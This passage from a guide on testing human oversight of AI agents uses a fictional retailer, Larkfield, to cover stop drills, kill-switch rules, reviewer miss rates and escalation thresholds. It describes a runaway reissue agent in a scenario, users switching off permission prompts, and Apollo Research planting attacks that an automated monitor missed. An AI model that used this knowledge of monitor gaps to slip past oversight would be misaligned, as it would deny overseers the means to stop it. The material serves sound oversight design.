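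Staff have to obey a stop as well. The warehouse supervisor in Larkfield's Friday scenario wanted the agent left running, and could defeat a stop that worked perfectly by packing the 12 queued orders. Organisers should tell the reviewer to give the stop in the usual way, without warning the warehouse, and then count the parcels that leave. If somebody restarts the agent without new evidence or the authority to do so, the stop has failed even though the software worked. Reporting the agent's obedience and the staff's separately helps, because an engineer can repair the agent but a manager has to deal with the staff.

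Twenty successful stops out of 20 would be encouraging, but by the Wilson formula they are compatible with a true failure rate as high as about one in six. Repeating the same easy stop is also less informative than varying the conditions, because a stop function that works 20 times on an idle agent might fail the first time the agent has three helpers and a full queue.

### Rules on kill switches

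Financial regulators already require firms to test whether they can stop automated trading. *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2017/589* (2017) requires investment firms that trade by algorithm to be able to cancel any or all of their unexecuted orders immediately, on every trading venue they use. Firms must also know which algorithm and which trader, desk or client is responsible for each order. Without a similar record, Larkfield couldn't find the orders a helper agent had placed.

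ESMA's *Kill functionality* (2017), guidance from the EU's financial markets regulator, allows a firm to combine switches and procedures instead of using a single switch, provided that one decision can immediately withdraw all orders or any subset of them.

Every year, the firm must test whether its systems and controls, including the kill function, can withstand twice the highest number of messages and twice the highest trading volume from the previous six months. The tests must not disturb live trading. The firm must then correct any deficiencies its annual assessment identifies. If Larkfield's busiest hour in the past six months produced 60 reissues, an equivalent test would check that the stop still works at 120 an hour.

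This is a demanding test of the equipment, but the regulation doesn't require firms to measure whether a trader decides to use the switch. For the people involved, it sets staffing requirements. Compliance staff must either have access to the kill function or always be able to reach someone who does. Risk and compliance staff also need enough authority to challenge the people responsible for the trading. Larkfield could test both requirements with a phone call at 23:40 on a Friday.

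Britain's Prudential Regulation Authority, which supervises banks, is more specific about speed and restarting. PRA (2018) expects firms to assess their kill switches periodically, including how fast the procedure works. Firms should also decide in advance what happens to outstanding orders, require a person to restart trading, and name who has the authority to do so. These are supervisory expectations, and firms decide how often to test. Within the EU, national supervisors had diverged in several areas, including testing, and ESMA (2026) issued a briefing in February to make their practices more consistent.

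AI law covers testing less thoroughly. Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires a stop function but no drill. Representative Ted Lieu introduced the *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026) in the U.S. House of Representatives on 23 July. As introduced, the bill would cover systems that took more than $100 million of computing power to develop, if the company earns at least $500 million a year from them.

These companies would have to maintain the ability to shut a system down, stop it from producing output, end users' access, or suspend particular accounts. The government would also have to consider requiring gentler measures, such as slowing a system or moving its work to a backup. Requiring these too would give companies a choice of partial and full stops, like the one Larkfield needs.

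But the bill doesn't require companies to test any of these abilities in advance. The government would verify a stop only after it had ordered one in response to a serious incident and the company had confirmed that it had complied. It could then use an audit, system data or an on-site inspection. Within 180 days of the bill becoming law, the government would also publish voluntary standards for shutting systems down, which could recommend drills.

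The bill also wouldn't require companies to report a failed test. They would have 15 days to report interference with a lawful shutdown instruction, but the bill excludes anything that happens during structured testing. This could encourage companies to test more honestly, since a bad result wouldn't involve the regulator. But a company that discovered in a drill that its stop mechanism doesn't work would have no duty under the bill to tell anyone.

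## Changing training and escalation rules after a drill

Suppose Ruth approves a second refund for the boots during a drill. She may have skipped the refund history, had no time to open it, misread it, or suspected a duplicate but not dared to refuse the refund. A course might help if she misread the history, but not if her queue leaves her no time to open it. Larkfield therefore needs to know why its reviewers missed planted errors before it changes their training or the rules that decide what reaches them.

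### Finding the cause of a miss

Organisers should first check that the screen showed the earlier refund. If it did, the drill's records can help separate the four causes:

| Cause | What the records show | First remedy to try |
|---|---|---|
| Not looking | The reviewer skips the refund history even in quiet hours | Show the earlier refund on the proposal itself |
| Not understanding | The reviewer opens the history and approves, then does the same again with plenty of time | Practise that kind of error |
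| Not daring | The reviewer had doubts, asked for permission, or refuses less often when a supervisor objects | Give clear authority and stop penalising reasonable refusals |
| Not having time | The reviewer misses errors in busy hours but catches similar ones in quiet hours | Send fewer items or add staff |

Ruth missed 38 of her 100 planted errors. In 24 of those misses she never opened the refund history, 19 in busy hours and five in quiet ones. Assuming the planted errors were split evenly between busy and quiet hours, she would have had 14 fewer of these misses if she had skipped the history as rarely in busy hours as in quiet ones.

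In the other 14 misses, she opened the history and approved the refund anyway. An organiser later mixed those 14 proposals with sound ones and gave her as long as she liked to review them. She approved ten again. She refused the other four, explaining that she had had doubts the first time but hadn't wanted another argument with her supervisor.

Training in how to read a refund history could therefore prevent about ten of Ruth's 38 misses, while a lighter load in busy hours might prevent 14. These numbers are small and come from one person, so Larkfield should check whether the rest of the desk shows the same pattern. It should also treat the records with some caution, because a log can show that Ruth opened a page but not that she read it, and her explanation may be partly hindsight.

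### How people missed a coding agent's mistakes

*Looks Fine to Me* traces misses in this way for people who oversee an AI agent. The researchers asked 36 people with at least basic Python skills to complete six short tasks with a coding agent, in two rounds of three. In each round, the agent wrote correct code for one task, code with an obvious defect for another, and code with a silent defect for the third. The automated checks caught the obvious defects but not the silent ones. The instructions warned participants that the checks covered only basic functions.

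In one task, the agent's code for adding up a member's charges ignored refunds instead of subtracting them. Rerunning the supplied example might not reveal the fault, but testing a charge with an equal refund would, because the balance should be zero.

Participants fixed 28 of the 71 silent defects for which the researchers had a result. They missed the other 43 at different stages:

| What happened | Misses |
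|---|---:|
| The person relied on the automated checks alone | 6 |
| The person made only general checks, such as rerunning the example | 23 |
| The person tested for a different fault | 5 |
| The person produced evidence of the defect but didn't recognise it | 5 |
| The person recognised the defect but didn't fix it | 4 |

In 37 of the 43 misses, people had done more than the required check, so telling them to "check more carefully" would probably have achieved little. They needed to know which check could expose the fault. At Larkfield, for example, a reviewer could read the complaint three times and still miss the duplicate, because it shows up only in the refund history.

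People had little idea that they had missed anything. In 34 of the 43 misses (79 per cent), they rated their confidence in the finished code at four or five out of five. Their ratings of how thoroughly they had checked were more informative, as long as the researchers compared each person's ratings with one another. Sixteen people caught one silent defect and missed the other, and on average they rated themselves 0.93 points more thorough on the one they caught. After a drill, Larkfield would learn more by asking Ruth which proposals she checked most closely than by asking how confident she felt.

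After the first round, participants saw how each of their three solutions had performed. They had resolved 10 of 36 silent defects (27.8 per cent) in that round, and they resolved 18 of 35 (51.4 per cent) in the second. The share of attempts that included an extra check stayed at about 91 per cent, but the share in which participants recognised the defect rose from 31 to 54 per cent.

This is encouraging for training that shows people their own mistakes, but every participant received the feedback, so the experiment can't separate the effect of feedback from the effect of practice. Some participants also became suspicious. One said the results suggested "there might be a trap in the questions". A third of the tasks did contain a silent defect, so suspicion was justified far more often than it would be at Larkfield.

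The extra alertness may also fade quickly. Participants resolved 12 of 24 silent defects (50 per cent) that came immediately after an obvious failure, but 1 of 11 (9.1 per cent) when one correct task came in between. The second figure comes from only six people, and the tasks varied greatly in difficulty, so the researchers call the result suggestive. If the effect is real, a reminder that the agent can fail would wear off long before Ruth saw her next bad refund, which comes after about 99 sound ones on average.

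### Training after a failed phishing test

Much larger trials have tested training people right after a mistake, though for phishing rather than AI oversight. In these trials, a company sends its staff fake scam emails, and anyone who falls for one sees a page of advice on spotting them.

*Understanding the Efficacy of Phishing Training in Practice*, by Ho, Mirian and colleagues, reports an eight-month trial with more than 19,500 employees of UC San Diego Health, a large American healthcare organisation. The organisation sent out ten different fake phishing emails. It randomly assigned each employee to one of four kinds of training page or to a control group, whose members saw only an error message when they clicked. On average, the trained groups failed 1.7 percentage points less often than the control group.

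The choice of email mattered far more. An email about an Outlook password fooled 1.6 per cent of the control group, while one about holiday policy fooled 31 per cent. A company with no control group that sent the holiday email before training and the password email afterwards could easily have credited the training with the improvement. Larkfield could make the same mistake if the errors it plants after a course are easier to spot than those it planted before.

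Staff completed only 24 per cent of the training sessions, and more than three quarters of the sessions lasted less than a minute. People who had completed an interactive session were 19 per cent less likely to fail later tests. The training may have worked, or more careful people may have been more likely to finish it.

*Phishing in Organizations* (2021) gives a less favourable result. A company sent eight fake phishing emails to 14,733 employees over 15 months and randomly chose half of them to see a voluntary training page whenever they fell for one. That half clicked on 3,593 emails, and the untrained half clicked on 3,087. The trial tested one way of delivering training, so it doesn't show that all training makes people worse.

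People may need a reminder more than a lesson. Lain, Jost and colleagues (2024), in *Content, Nudges and Incentives*, sent three fake emails to 4,554 employees of another organisation's workforce over six weeks. The table covers people who had already failed a test, and counts those who went on to enter login details in response to all three emails:

| What people received after failing | People | Fell for all three |
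|---|---:|---:|
| Nothing, not even notice of the failure | 127 | 10 |
| A training page | 151 | 1 |
| A warning email without a lesson | 136 | 2 |

The warning worked about as well as the lesson, which suggests that these employees mostly knew what a scam looked like but weren't paying attention. Training worked about as well when it came a day later, so Larkfield may lose little by waiting until the end of a drill to reveal the planted errors, though the trial didn't test a delay of weeks. A prize of chocolate for reporting fake emails didn't clearly help. Compulsory training for people who had failed twice didn't clearly help either, but only about 20 people in that comparison received it, too few to rule out a useful effect.

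If someone keeps missing errors, Larkfield might do better to add a safeguard or offer them different work than to repeat the same course. *Breaking Bad Email Habits* (Hydari, Adjerid and colleagues, 2026) analysed the records of 19,341 university employees over 17 phishing tests. People who clicked on one fake email clicked on the next 20 per cent of the time, compared with 9 per cent for everyone else. Most of the repeat clicking seemed to reflect lasting differences between people, not the effect of having failed.

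Repeat clicking also varied with the content of the training page. Pages that urged people to report suspicious emails, or explained how scams play on emotions and mental shortcuts, were linked to less repeat clicking, while pages that marked up the warning signs in the email were linked to slightly more. The university had not designed a randomized comparison of the pages, so this evidence is weaker than the evidence from the trials.

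These results are a poor reason to abandon training at Larkfield. Spotting scams is a small part of most people's jobs, but checking refunds is Ruth's main job, and she may take more interest in her own mistakes. The participants in the coding experiment also had time set aside to review their results and try again. Larkfield could do the same by giving each reviewer half an hour of paid time to go over a few of their own misses and practice finding the evidence that would have exposed each one.

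Reviewers may also need to learn what their job is. *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (2025) describes workshops where people planned how to oversee an AI that graded students' tests. At first, most wanted to grade every test themselves and compare the marks. They later decided it was more achievable to check a subset, including tests with zero or full marks, where they expected the AI to do worse. The workshops show how people approach the task, but not how many errors they would have caught. Larkfield's equivalent would be to teach Ruth which refunds need five minutes and which need only one.

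If reviewers aren't looking in the right place, changing the screen may help more than a training course. In the *Phishing in Organizations* trial, employees who saw no warning on the fake emails clicked 3,964 times, while equal-sized groups clicked 1,427 times with a short warning and 1,289 times with a detailed one, about two thirds less. Larkfield could add a line to the proposal such as "Customer received a refund for this item on 3 June". But the company in the trial knew which emails were fake, while Larkfield's software would have to recognise each duplicate refund. Reviewers might also stop checking proposals that carry no warning.

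A clearer display doesn't guarantee better decisions either. The new display in *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* listed the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. People who missed an error with it were more confident in the agent than people who missed one with the old display. Only 12 people took part, but the result is a good reason to measure catch rates again after any redesign.

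### Sending reviewers fewer and better items

If misses cluster in busy hours, Larkfield should change its escalation rule, which decides what goes to a person. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) gives a simple version. The system asks a person whenever at least one of these is true:

- p < τ
- the action is irreversible
- cost > B

Here p is the estimated chance that the agent will succeed, τ is the lowest chance the company will accept, and B is the most the agent may spend by itself. If Larkfield set τ at 0.95 and B at £100, the agent could issue a £30 refund with a p of 0.98 by itself, unless the money was going to a new bank account.

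The estimate of p needs checking because, as Reid and colleagues note, language models often misstate their confidence. If an audit finds that one in ten refunds rated 0.98 is wrong, the rating isn't safe to use. The rule should also name particular actions and amounts, because people would interpret "send up anything risky" differently. When people labelled the risk of the 125 agent actions in Turan's capacity model, they agreed only moderately (kappa = 0.52).

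#### Thresholds that fit the busiest days

A review team can be overloaded often even when its average workload is manageable. *When Can Fraud Operations Authorize Automation?* (2026) simulated rules for sending suspicious transactions to human reviewers. The rule sent an average of 46 per cent of cases to people with one dataset and 43 per cent with another. If staff could review at most 50 per cent, the workload would exceed that limit in 41 per cent of simulated periods with the first dataset and 11 per cent with the second. The simulation counted cases but did not model how long each took, so a real team would also need to allow for difficult ones.

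Larkfield should therefore base its thresholds on the Monday after Christmas as well as an ordinary day. Reid and colleagues recommend setting a capacity limit for each level of risk and deciding beforehand what happens when the load exceeds it. The approval desk could hold small refunds until the next morning, since waiting does little harm. It shouldn't start paying refunds to new bank accounts without review just because the queue is long.

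A new threshold also makes the old catch rate unreliable. Suppose 10,000 proposals include 100 bad ones. If reviewers see every proposal and catch 62 per cent of the bad ones, they stop 62. Larkfield then sends them only the riskiest 3,000 proposals, which include 80 of the bad ones. Reviewers now have to catch 62 of those 80, or 77.5 per cent, to stop as many as before.

They might manage it, because they have more time for each proposal and bad ones are less rare. But *READY or Not* (2026), a framework for testing AI agents before companies deploy them, warns that a more selective rule may leave people with harder cases. Larkfield would have to repeat the drill with the new mix of proposals to find out.

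#### Sorting by reversibility

Reviewers' time is best spent on actions that nobody can undo. Larkfield can cancel a reissued parcel until the van leaves, and it can correct an address until someone prints the label. It can't take back an email, and it may never recover money from a stranger's account. Whether an action can be undone may also depend on the time, so a reissue that needs no approval at 20:00 might need it at 00:50.

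Some users of Claude Code already sort actions in this way. *Running auto mode in production* (Vorwerck, 2026), an article on Anthropic's product blog, describes an engineer at Nuro, a self-driving technology company, who built a filter that approved the routine 90 per cent of actions and sent the sensitive ones to a person. A manager at Garner Health, a healthcare technology company, doesn't let the automated check approve messages to other people. The vendor chose to feature these satisfied customers, so their accounts are useful as examples of rules but weak evidence that the rules work.

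#### Asking about plans instead of single steps

People seem more willing to object when they see a whole plan. Anthropic reports that Claude Code users refuse 3 per cent of requests to take a single action but 39 per cent of the plans Claude presents for approval. A plan shows what the steps are for, and a person can change it before work begins.

The gap doesn't show that people catch 13 times as many errors in plans. People may reject a plan because they prefer another approach, and most single actions are probably safe and deserve approval. An agent can also depart from an approved plan. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi cite interviews by Dhanorkar and colleagues with developers, some of whom treated the plan as a faithful guide to what the agent would do.

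Plans could still help Larkfield's monitoring desk. On the Friday night, the agent could have presented one plan to replace every parcel that the courier's feed listed as lost, with the expected number and cost. A reviewer would be more likely to question 60 replacements in one plan than to notice a fault in 60 separate orders. The agent should have to ask again if it exceeds the approved number.

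#### Adding another reviewer

A second reviewer helps most when the two people make different mistakes. If each independently catches 62 per cent of bad refunds, both will miss 0.38 × 0.38, or 14 per cent, so together they catch 86 per cent. But if either can refuse a refund, a false-alarm rate of 3 per cent for each becomes about 6 per cent for the pair. The pair will catch fewer than 86 per cent of bad refunds if both skip the refund history when they are rushed.

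The second check should therefore use different evidence where possible. *Auditable Human-Agent Teams for Autonomous X-ray Experimentation* (2026) describes three experiments in which a person worked with a team of AI agents at an X-ray facility. The agents often found problems in code and logs, while the person could check whether the results made physical sense. The person also made mistakes. In one experiment, the person said the team had collected no data, and the lead agent used the files on disk to correct the error.

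At Larkfield, one reviewer could judge the complaint while another checks where the money is going, without knowing the first reviewer's decision. Doing this for every refund would take far too much time, so it makes sense only for large payments and new bank accounts.

Extra checking also delays everything else, as *Queue & AI* (2026) shows with a mathematical model of work that people share with AI. The delay can be large on a busy desk. In the simple queue model for Larkfield's monitoring desk, each alert takes five minutes to handle and waits 25 minutes on average. If a new checklist adds 30 seconds per alert, the average wait rises to about an hour. The checklist might help a reviewer recognise a fault but delay the stop until after the van has left.

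### Replacing routine approval with an automated check

Larkfield could go further and let software approve routine refunds without a person, as Anthropic did with many actions in Claude Code. One reason to do so is that routine human approval gives little protection. In the experiment with 1,053 testers, people stopped far fewer dangerous commands than the automated check did.

Many users had also chosen to bypass permission requests. Anthropic reports that by June 2026, 49.5 per cent of active users of the command-line version had written a rule that let some commands run without asking, and many of these rules were broad enough to allow almost anything. A quarter of interactive sessions started with permission requests switched off, so without an automated check, the commands in those sessions would probably have run unchecked.

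Organisers can also test software much more often than they can test people. Apollo Research inserted artificial attacks into records of real coding work and gave Anthropic some of the attacks that a software check had missed. Anthropic strengthened the check, and Apollo tested it again, partly with attacks that Anthropic had never seen. Across the seen and unseen attacks combined, the share that the check missed fell from 12 to 7 per cent. Apollo designed the attacks to be difficult, so the 7 per cent isn't an estimate of how often the check would miss attacks in everyday use.

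However, one fault in an automated check can affect every customer at once, while Larkfield's reviewers are unlikely to all make the same mistake on the same day. The check may also miss a new kind of fraud completely, and nobody will notice if people no longer see ordinary refunds. Most of the evidence for Claude Code's check comes from the company that sells it.

Anthropic still recommends that people review Claude's actions for high-stakes changes to production infrastructure, the systems that a company's live services depend on. Vorwerck quotes an engineer at Gusto, a business software company, who uses the automated check for most work but reviews each action himself when he changes such systems. He weighs the time he saves against how likely and how catastrophic a mistake would be.

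Larkfield could sensibly let software approve small refunds to the original card and have people decide on large refunds and refunds to new bank accounts. It should also keep sending people a random sample of the refunds that software would approve, to find out what the software misses.

The handover back to people should have its own drill. Claude Code returns to manual approval if its check blocks three actions in a row, or 20 in a session, and the agent can't make progress. The user, who may have paid no attention for hours, must then judge actions that the software has just flagged as suspicious. If Larkfield adopted a similar rule, organisers should test reviewers at the handover, without first giving them time to catch up.

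### Rotation, separate roles and practice without AI

Reviewers may lose the skills they need if software does most of the work. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, argue that oversight wears down the person who does it, and they propose changes to schedules, jobs and training as well as to software. Their paper argues a position and doesn't include a trial. Some of its proposals have support from other research, but several remain untested as remedies for poor oversight of AI agents:

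| Proposal | What Larkfield could do | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Breaks | Stop for ten minutes between batches | Buser found no fall in airport screeners' detection over an hour without breaks, but more distress |
| Rotation | Alternate refund reviews with phone calls | No trial reported; EU airport rules require screeners to change tasks or take a break |
| Separate roles | Keep refund reviewers out of the team that gains from fast approvals | No trial reported |
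| Practice without AI | Decide some complaints without the agent's proposal | No trial reported; American reactor operators must practise abnormal events every year |
| Deciding first | Record a decision before seeing the agent's | A 2021 paper by Buçinca and colleagues reports that such methods can reduce over-reliance |
| Action after a missed planted error | Trigger a break, a change of task or retraining | No trial reported |

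The lack of a trial matters less for separating roles than for some of the other changes. If Ruth's bonus depends on how many refunds she clears, she has an obvious reason to approve them quickly. Removing that incentive is easy and would be sensible even if a drill couldn't detect the effect.

Rotation has a clearer drawback, because a reviewer who returns after two weeks on the phones may be fresher but may also have missed a change in the agent's behaviour. Larkfield could begin by having reviewers switch tasks during the day, which would break up long runs of approvals without keeping anyone away from reviewing for long.

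*Looks Fine to Me* gives some indirect support for practice without AI. In its experiment, advanced programmers resolved 57 per cent of silent defects, intermediate programmers 39 per cent and beginners 17 per cent, while experience with AI agents made no clear difference. The experiment included only seven advanced programmers and six beginners, and it didn't test whether practice keeps skills from fading. Still, the results suggest that a refund reviewer benefits more from knowing how to judge refunds than from knowing how to operate the agent.

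Reid and colleagues also recommend keeping some decisions for people so that they maintain their skills. Larkfield could give each reviewer ten complaints a week without the agent's proposal. The results would also help Larkfield work out why reviewers approve proposals they should refuse. If Ruth refuses duplicates when she works alone but approves them when the agent proposes them, she already knows how to recognise a duplicate, and more lessons on duplicates are unlikely to help.

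Having reviewers decide before they see the agent's answer would protect them from its influence during ordinary work, but reviews would take longer and people may dislike the practice. Larkfield could require it only for large refunds, where a few extra minutes are easier to justify.

Mitchell and colleagues warn that records of missed errors and review times are also a form of workplace surveillance, and that managers may use them to judge staff. If Larkfield sets a minimum review time of 40 seconds, reviewers may simply leave each refund open for that long. One missed error may be bad luck, so it could justify a short break but not compulsory retraining.

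## Setting targets and testing again

After Larkfield has changed its training and escalation rules, it should decide how well the desk needs to perform before running the next drill. Once the scores are in, managers can easily settle for whatever the desk achieved.

### Working back from the harm

A target should depend on the harm that errors would do if reviewers missed them. Larkfield can calculate one from the number of errors, the share that other safeguards fail to stop, and the cost of each:

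required success rate = 1 − acceptable loss ÷ (errors × share other safeguards miss × cost of each)

Suppose the approval desk handles 10,000 proposals a month. About 1 per cent are bad, and one in 5,000 would send money to a stranger's account. At the monitoring desk, if nobody stops a runaway agent, it sends 60 wrong orders, at £40 each, before the van leaves.

| Error | Number a year | Share other safeguards miss | Cost of each | Acceptable yearly loss | Required success rate |
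|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Duplicate refund | 1,200 | 80% | £50 | £12,000 | 75% |
| Refund to a stranger's account | 24 | 50% | £1,000 | £600 | 95% |
| Runaway reissue agent | 10 | 100% | £2,400 | £3,000 | 87.5% |

Managers should decide how much loss is acceptable, and where errors hurt people, they should express it as a number of cases instead of a sum of money. Larkfield also needs to set a maximum false-alarm rate. The target also depends on the number of errors, which is uncertain. If the share of bad proposals is 1.8 per cent, the top of the range from Larkfield's audit, the target for duplicates rises from 75 to 86 per cent.

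The formula assumes that reviewers are as good at catching the agent's own errors as they are at catching planted ones. They may be worse, because a confusing complaint can mislead both the agent and the reviewer. Ghanem (2026), in *Builder, Defender, Breaker*, a paper on AI in software security, gives the share of items that go wrong without anyone noticing as:

average error rate × average miss rate + covariance

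The covariance is positive when the items that are hard for the agent are also hard for the reviewers. Suppose half of Larkfield's complaints are simple and half are confusing. The agent gets 0.2 per cent of the simple ones wrong and 1.8 per cent of the confusing ones, and reviewers miss 20 per cent of the errors in simple complaints and 60 per cent in confusing ones. Multiplying the averages, 1 per cent and 40 per cent, gives an estimate of 40 missed errors in 10,000 proposals, but the actual number is 56.

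If Larkfield planted errors evenly across both kinds of complaint, it would measure a miss rate of 40 per cent, although reviewers miss 56 per cent of the agent's real errors. It should therefore plant most errors in the kinds of complaint the agent gets wrong most often. The same problem arises when a company multiplies the miss rates of two safeguards. Ghanem offers the formula as a way to measure the problem and reports no new experiment.

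Nuclear regulation combines targets based on ordinary performance with targets based on harm. NRC's *Technical Basis for Performance Indicators* (2024) describes a first threshold that about 95 per cent of plants would meet, so a plant that crosses it is doing unusually badly. Where the data allow, further thresholds mark performance that would raise the yearly chance of damage to the reactor core by one in 100,000, and then by one in 10,000. For emergency preparedness, which includes drills, the NRC found no risk basis for setting a score at which a plant must shut down.

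Larkfield could also use two levels. If its desk normally catches 85 per cent of duplicates, a fall to 78 per cent is worth investigating, even though that rate still meets the target of 75.

### Counting only the faults that the desk stops

At the monitoring desk, the target should apply to the combined success rate, which is the share of planted faults that reviewers notice, act on in time and actually halt. Suppose Larkfield plants 40 faults:

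| Stage | Faults | Share of the previous stage | Share of all 40 |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Planted | 40 | | |
| Noticed | 32 | 80% | 80% |
| Acted on in time | 28 | 88% | 70% |
| Actually halted | 26 | 93% | **65%** |

The desk stopped only 65 per cent of the faults, although each stage looks respectable by itself. The 95 per cent interval runs from about 50 to 78 per cent, so the desk is unlikely to have missed its 87.5 per cent target by chance.

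Comparing the stages also shows where improvement would help most. If reviewers noticed every fault and the other two stages stayed the same, the combined rate would rise to 81 per cent. It would rise to 74 per cent if reviewers acted in time on every fault they noticed, and to 70 per cent if the stop function never failed. The gain from noticing more faults may be smaller in practice, because the eight faults reviewers missed were probably harder to deal with.

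NRC staff take a similar approach to emergency declarations at nuclear plants. They want to evaluate accuracy and timeliness in both exercises and real emergencies, even if the plant later retracts the declaration. *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (2026), a review of AI agents, also proposes measuring the reviewer's mental workload and how well the organisation recovers. Larkfield could add a fourth stage to its table for faults where staff also retrieved every wrong parcel.

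### How many planted errors prove a target

Larkfield's reviewers need to catch 59 planted errors in a row to show, with 95 per cent confidence, that they catch at least 95 per cent. If their true catch rate is 95 per cent, the chance of catching n errors in a row is 0.95ⁿ, which is 5.1 per cent for 58 errors and 4.8 per cent for 59. Reviewers below the target would therefore pass less than one time in 20.

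If Larkfield allows some misses, it needs more errors:

| Catch rate to prove | No misses | One miss | Two misses |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| At least 90% | 29 | 46 | 61 |
| At least 95% | 59 | 93 | 124 |
| At least 99% | 299 | 473 | 628 |

Good reviewers often fail the shortest test, which allows no misses in 59 errors. A desk with a true catch rate of 99 per cent has only a 55 per cent chance of passing it, but an 87 per cent chance of passing the test that allows two misses in 124 errors. Failing the short test is therefore weak evidence that a desk's true catch rate is below 95 per cent.

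Larkfield has to choose the number of permitted misses in advance. If it plans a test with 59 errors, sees one miss and then extends the test to 93, it gives the desk a second chance. A desk that catches exactly 95 per cent of errors would then pass about 7.5 per cent of the time instead of 5 per cent.

Rare, serious errors take the longest to test. Refunds to strangers' accounts occur about twice a month at Larkfield. Planting one a week across the whole desk would triple the number that reviewers see, and it would still take more than a year to plant 59.

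These numbers also assume that each planted error is a separate test. That isn't true if reviewers warn one another, if 20 errors come from the same template, or if one tired reviewer gets several on the same shift. A common rough correction multiplies the number of errors by:

1 + (m − 1) × r

Here m is the number of errors in each group and r is how strongly results within a group are correlated, from 0 to 1. With four errors per shift and an r of 0.2, the multiplier is 1.6, so the number of errors needed rises from 59 to 95.

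### Testing until the desk passes

A desk can pass almost any test if it gets enough attempts. Suppose the pass mark is 19 out of 20. A desk that truly catches 85 per cent has an 18 per cent chance of passing once:

0.85²⁰ + 20 × 0.15 × 0.85¹⁹ = 0.18

If Larkfield has an 18 per cent chance of passing each attempt, its chance of passing at least once in five is 1 − 0.82⁵, or about 63 per cent. If it then files only a passing result, its records will show a catch rate of 95 per cent.

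Pooling the results prevents this. The same desk would have to catch 95 out of 100 across all five attempts, and the chance of that is less than 2 in 1,000. NRC describes a similar drill indicator, which counts every objective that emergency staff missed over the previous eight quarters.

Larkfield should also set the number of attempts before it begins and use fresh errors each time. If it changes the training or the screen between attempts, it can start a new pool, but it should keep the old results on file and limit how often it does this.

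A sequential test allows organisers to check the results as they arrive without giving the desk extra chances to pass. For example, Larkfield could start the score at zero, add one point for each catch and subtract ten for each miss. The desk passes at 27 points and fails at −27. A desk that catches 85 per cent of errors would pass at most about 5 per cent of the time, and one that catches 95 per cent would fail about as rarely. A strong desk could finish by catching the first 27 errors, but one that catches 90 per cent could either pass or fail after a long test. Passing is also weaker evidence than 59 catches in a row, because this test only distinguishes a catch rate of 95 per cent from one of 85 per cent.

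#### Scores that improve by themselves

People who do badly on one test tend to do better on the next, even if nobody helps them, because their low score was partly bad luck. Statisticians call this regression to the mean. Going by the airport data, only about 37 per cent of the variation in reviewers' scores after 25 planted errors each reflects real differences between them. A reviewer who scores 20 points below the desk's average would therefore score only about seven points below it on the next test. If Larkfield sent her on a course between the two tests, it would probably credit the course with the 13-point improvement.

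The same caution applies in airports. Becker and colleagues note that American screeners must attend remedial training if their score for fictional threats falls below a standard in any month. Some of the improvement after training is probably chance, because a low score in one month may partly reflect bad luck. Larkfield could separate the effect of training from chance by training a randomly chosen half of its low scorers immediately and retesting everyone before it trains the rest.

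Reviewers may also score better because they recognise the planted errors. Ghanem recommends keeping test items confidential and rotating them. The NRC's *requal examination principles* for American reactor operators cap the share of exam items repeated between crews in the same training cycle at 50 per cent. Larkfield can measure the problem by mixing old and new errors of similar difficulty. If reviewers catch 90 per cent of the old errors and 70 per cent of the new ones, 70 per cent is the better estimate of their catch rate.

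### When to test again

A drill result applies to a particular agent, workload and group of reviewers. Ghanem recommends measuring again whenever the model, its supplier or its specialised training changes. Burugupalli, Matos-Filipe and colleagues (2026), in *VITAL*, a framework for validating AI agents in drug development, add changes to instructions, data sources, tools, permissions and intended use. Larkfield could use these triggers:

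| Trigger | What to test |
|---|---|
| A new model, or new tools or instructions for the agent | Errors that the changed agent really makes |
| A busier hour than any in the last drill | The same kinds of error at the new load |
| A new reviewer, or many changes of staff | The newcomer before working alone, then the whole desk |
| A new screen or escalation rule | The new mix of proposals |
| A serious error that reviewers missed | Several variations on that error |
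| Three months without a drill | A sample of every kind of error |

Larkfield needs routine measurements to notice a change in load. Reid and colleagues suggest tracking, among other things, how old the queue is and how many approvals each person gives an hour. If the load exceeds what reviewers can sustain, the system should slow down, pause low-priority agents or bring in more reviewers. Larkfield shouldn't wait for a new drill before doing this.

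#### How regulated professions do it

American rules for people who examine Pap smears, which are cell samples used to screen for cervical cancer, set out both the interval and the consequences of failure. Under eCFR's *Title 42*, the online text of the federal regulations, each person takes a test of ten slides at least once a year and has to score 90 per cent. The consequences become more serious with each failure:

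| Failure | What follows |
|---|---|
| First | Another ten-slide test within 45 days |
| Second | Training, and re-examination of all the person's new slides until they score 90 per cent on 20 slides |
| Third | An immediate stop to this work until the person completes at least 35 hours of formal education and scores 90 per cent on another 20 slides |

This is a good model for protecting the public while someone retrains, but the ten-slide tests are too short to be reliable. If every slide counted equally, a person who reads 80 per cent correctly would have a 38 per cent chance of passing one test and a 61 per cent chance of passing at least one of two. The 20-slide test is better because the same person would pass it only 21 per cent of the time.

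Professional bodies objected to these rules. Birdsong, Howell and colleagues (2006), in *Scientific issues related to the cytology proficiency testing regulations*, argued that slides of unequal difficulty made the results unfair. In one workshop, 67 per cent of participants gave the expected answer for one slide, while 92 and 94 per cent did so for two others with the same official diagnosis. In a different programme, nearly a third of the conventional slides showing mild abnormalities failed a trial with ordinary examiners, even though three specialists had agreed on every slide. Birdsong and colleagues wanted organisers to test every slide before use and keep checking it afterwards, because stains fade and glass gets scratched.

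They also proposed testing most people every five years, because they knew of no evidence that skill declined after a test. They represented people who had to take the test, so they had a reason to prefer fewer tests. Five years would be far too long for Larkfield in any case. Ruth may remember how to recognise a duplicate and still become less careful within months, as the study of GitHub reviewers suggests, and the agent will probably change several times a year.

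Reactor operators in the United States take an operating test every year and a written exam every 24 months. According to the NRC's *Licensed Operator Requalification Program and Licensed Operator Performance*, inspectors check what a plant does about anyone who fails, such as removing them from shifts, retraining them and testing them again. If at least half fail, the NRC may also inspect the training programme. If half of Larkfield's desk fails, Larkfield should also review its training and working conditions, since a poor screen or an impossible workload would be a more likely cause than half the reviewers happening to be poor.

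### Validating human review as a control

Companies often lower their estimate of an AI system's risk because a person reviews its work. Burugupalli and colleagues object to doing this without evidence and call human oversight "a control requiring validation". In their framework, a company first assesses the risk as if there were no reviewer, then tests whether the review works.

The company has to set its acceptance criteria before the test. It also has to check that the reviewer can see a failure when they are supposed to intervene, and still has enough information, authority and time to prevent the harm. A reviewer who sees only the final recommendation may not be able to tell that the agent left out an important source an hour earlier.

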